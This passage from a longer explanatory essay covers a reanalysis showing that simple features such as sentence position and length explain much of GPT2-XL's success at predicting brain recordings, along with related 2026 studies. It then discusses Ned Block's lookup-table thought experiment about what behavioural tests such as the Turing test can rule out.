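A score of 0 means the model predicts no better than a constant guess, and 1 means perfect prediction. Scores are usually far below 1, partly because brain recordings are very noisy.

In 2021 Schrimpf and colleagues compared how well 43 models predicted three sets of brain recordings. GPT2-XL, a language model from 2019, scored highest, and on one set it predicted all the variation that was not noise. They took this as evidence that the brain, like GPT2-XL, may be optimised to predict the next word. Even untrained models, with random connection strengths, predicted brain activity well. This led to speculation that the transformer, the design behind most language models, is inherently brain-like.

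In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the same recordings with much simpler predictors. They concentrated on two experiments in which people read passages of three or four sentences and a scanner recorded their brain activity once after each sentence.

Earlier studies had split sentences at random between the fitting and test data, so neighbouring sentences from one passage often fell on opposite sides. Brain activity recorded at nearby times tends to be similar whatever the person is reading, so a predictor can do well by identifying which sentences are neighbours. Feghhi and colleagues built one that contained only this information and nothing about the words. It scored higher than GPT2-XL in both experiments and accounted for 82% and 63% of the variation that GPT2-XL had explained.

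The researchers then removed this advantage by keeping each passage entirely in either the training set or the test set. A sentence's position in its passage and its length in words then accounted for 98% and 100% of what untrained GPT2-XL explained. An untrained network can carry this information without processing language, because it marks the position of each word and the researchers added up its activity over all the words in a sentence. Its success is therefore not evidence that transformers are brain-like.

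The trained model did better, but simple features still came close. The table gives the average brain scores. Each predictor after the first row includes the features in the rows above it, except GPT2-XL, which is included again only in the last row.

| Predictor | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained GPT2-XL alone | 0.0315 | 0.0371 |
| Sentence position and length | 0.0134 | 0.0314 |
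| Adding word meanings, regardless of context | 0.0248 | 0.0395 |
| Adding meanings in context and sentence structure | 0.0268 | 0.0425 |
| Adding trained GPT2-XL | 0.0319 | 0.0449 |

Position and length alone reached 43% of GPT2-XL's score in the first experiment and 85% in the second. With word meanings added, the simple predictor outscored GPT2-XL in the second experiment. Feghhi and colleagues took these word meanings from another transformer, but got similar results with GloVe, an older method that gives each word a fixed representation. Adding GPT2-XL to all the other features still improved the predictions, so it captured some information that the simple features lacked.

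In another set of recordings, from electrodes in the brains of five people reading single sentences, a word's position in the sentence accounted for about 82% of what trained GPT2-XL explained. The researchers who collected these data found that activity changed over the course of a sentence, probably as readers built up its meaning. A predictor that only counts words can track that change without representing any meaning. So even if the change comes from a process of real interest, a high score would not show that a language model shares that process.

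Feghhi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine datasets with large amounts of recording from each person, where GPT2-XL might have a greater advantage over simple features. A later paper, *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026), finds that language models predict brain activity during stories in Mandarin, English and French. But a model's success at predicting words did not explain which of its layers best matched the brain, which is evidence against next-word prediction as the main reason for the match.

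*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) takes a more direct approach by changing the models. One model was trained to resemble brain recordings less while preserving its ability to model language, and a comparison model kept the resemblance. The first model did worse on linguistic tasks. This is evidence that whatever makes a model resemble the brain is useful for language, which would be surprising if the resemblance came only from position and length. It does not show that the model and the brain use the information in the same way, because removing the resemblance may also have removed knowledge of word meanings that many different mechanisms could use.

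### A machine that looks up every reply

The sphinx would fail a more demanding test, but the philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that no test of behaviour alone could exclude every wrong mechanism. He imagined a machine whose programmers had written down every sensible conversation that could fit within the time limit of a Turing test. After each message from the judge, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way as the conversation so far and sends the next line. Its replies all make sense, but it only searches a list. Block concluded that the intelligence in the conversation belongs to the programmers.

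This fake is simple in principle but impossibly large. Suppose the judge sends four messages of 20 words and has ten sensible choices for each word. That allows 10²⁰ versions of the first message and 10⁸⁰ versions of all four. The machine needs at least one stored reply for each version, and 10⁸⁰ is roughly the usual estimate of the number of atoms in the observable universe. A conversation of this length would fit easily into the five minutes that Jones and Bergen allowed.

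Block anticipated the objection that nobody could build the machine. He was arguing about what intelligence is, so the machine only had to be logically possible. If intelligence were just the ability to reply sensibly, the machine would be intelligent, and he thought it plainly was not.

The table's size matters much more to someone assessing a real program. A program that holds a long, unrestricted conversation cannot be using a complete table of replies, because a table that large could not exist. It must have some way of producing replies to messages its makers did not foresee. Passing the test therefore rules out one wrong mechanism but leaves many others possible.

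A table may be practical for a simple task. Steady walking repeats the same stride, and recording one stride at 100 moments would take only 4,200 numbers for the sphinx's 42 actuators. Replaying that stride might keep a simulated fly walking across a flat floor as long as nothing disturbed it. If experimenters tilted the floor or pushed the body at unpredictable moments, the table would need many more entries and would soon become impractical. A trained network like the sphinx's might still work, because it can respond to new combinations of signals.
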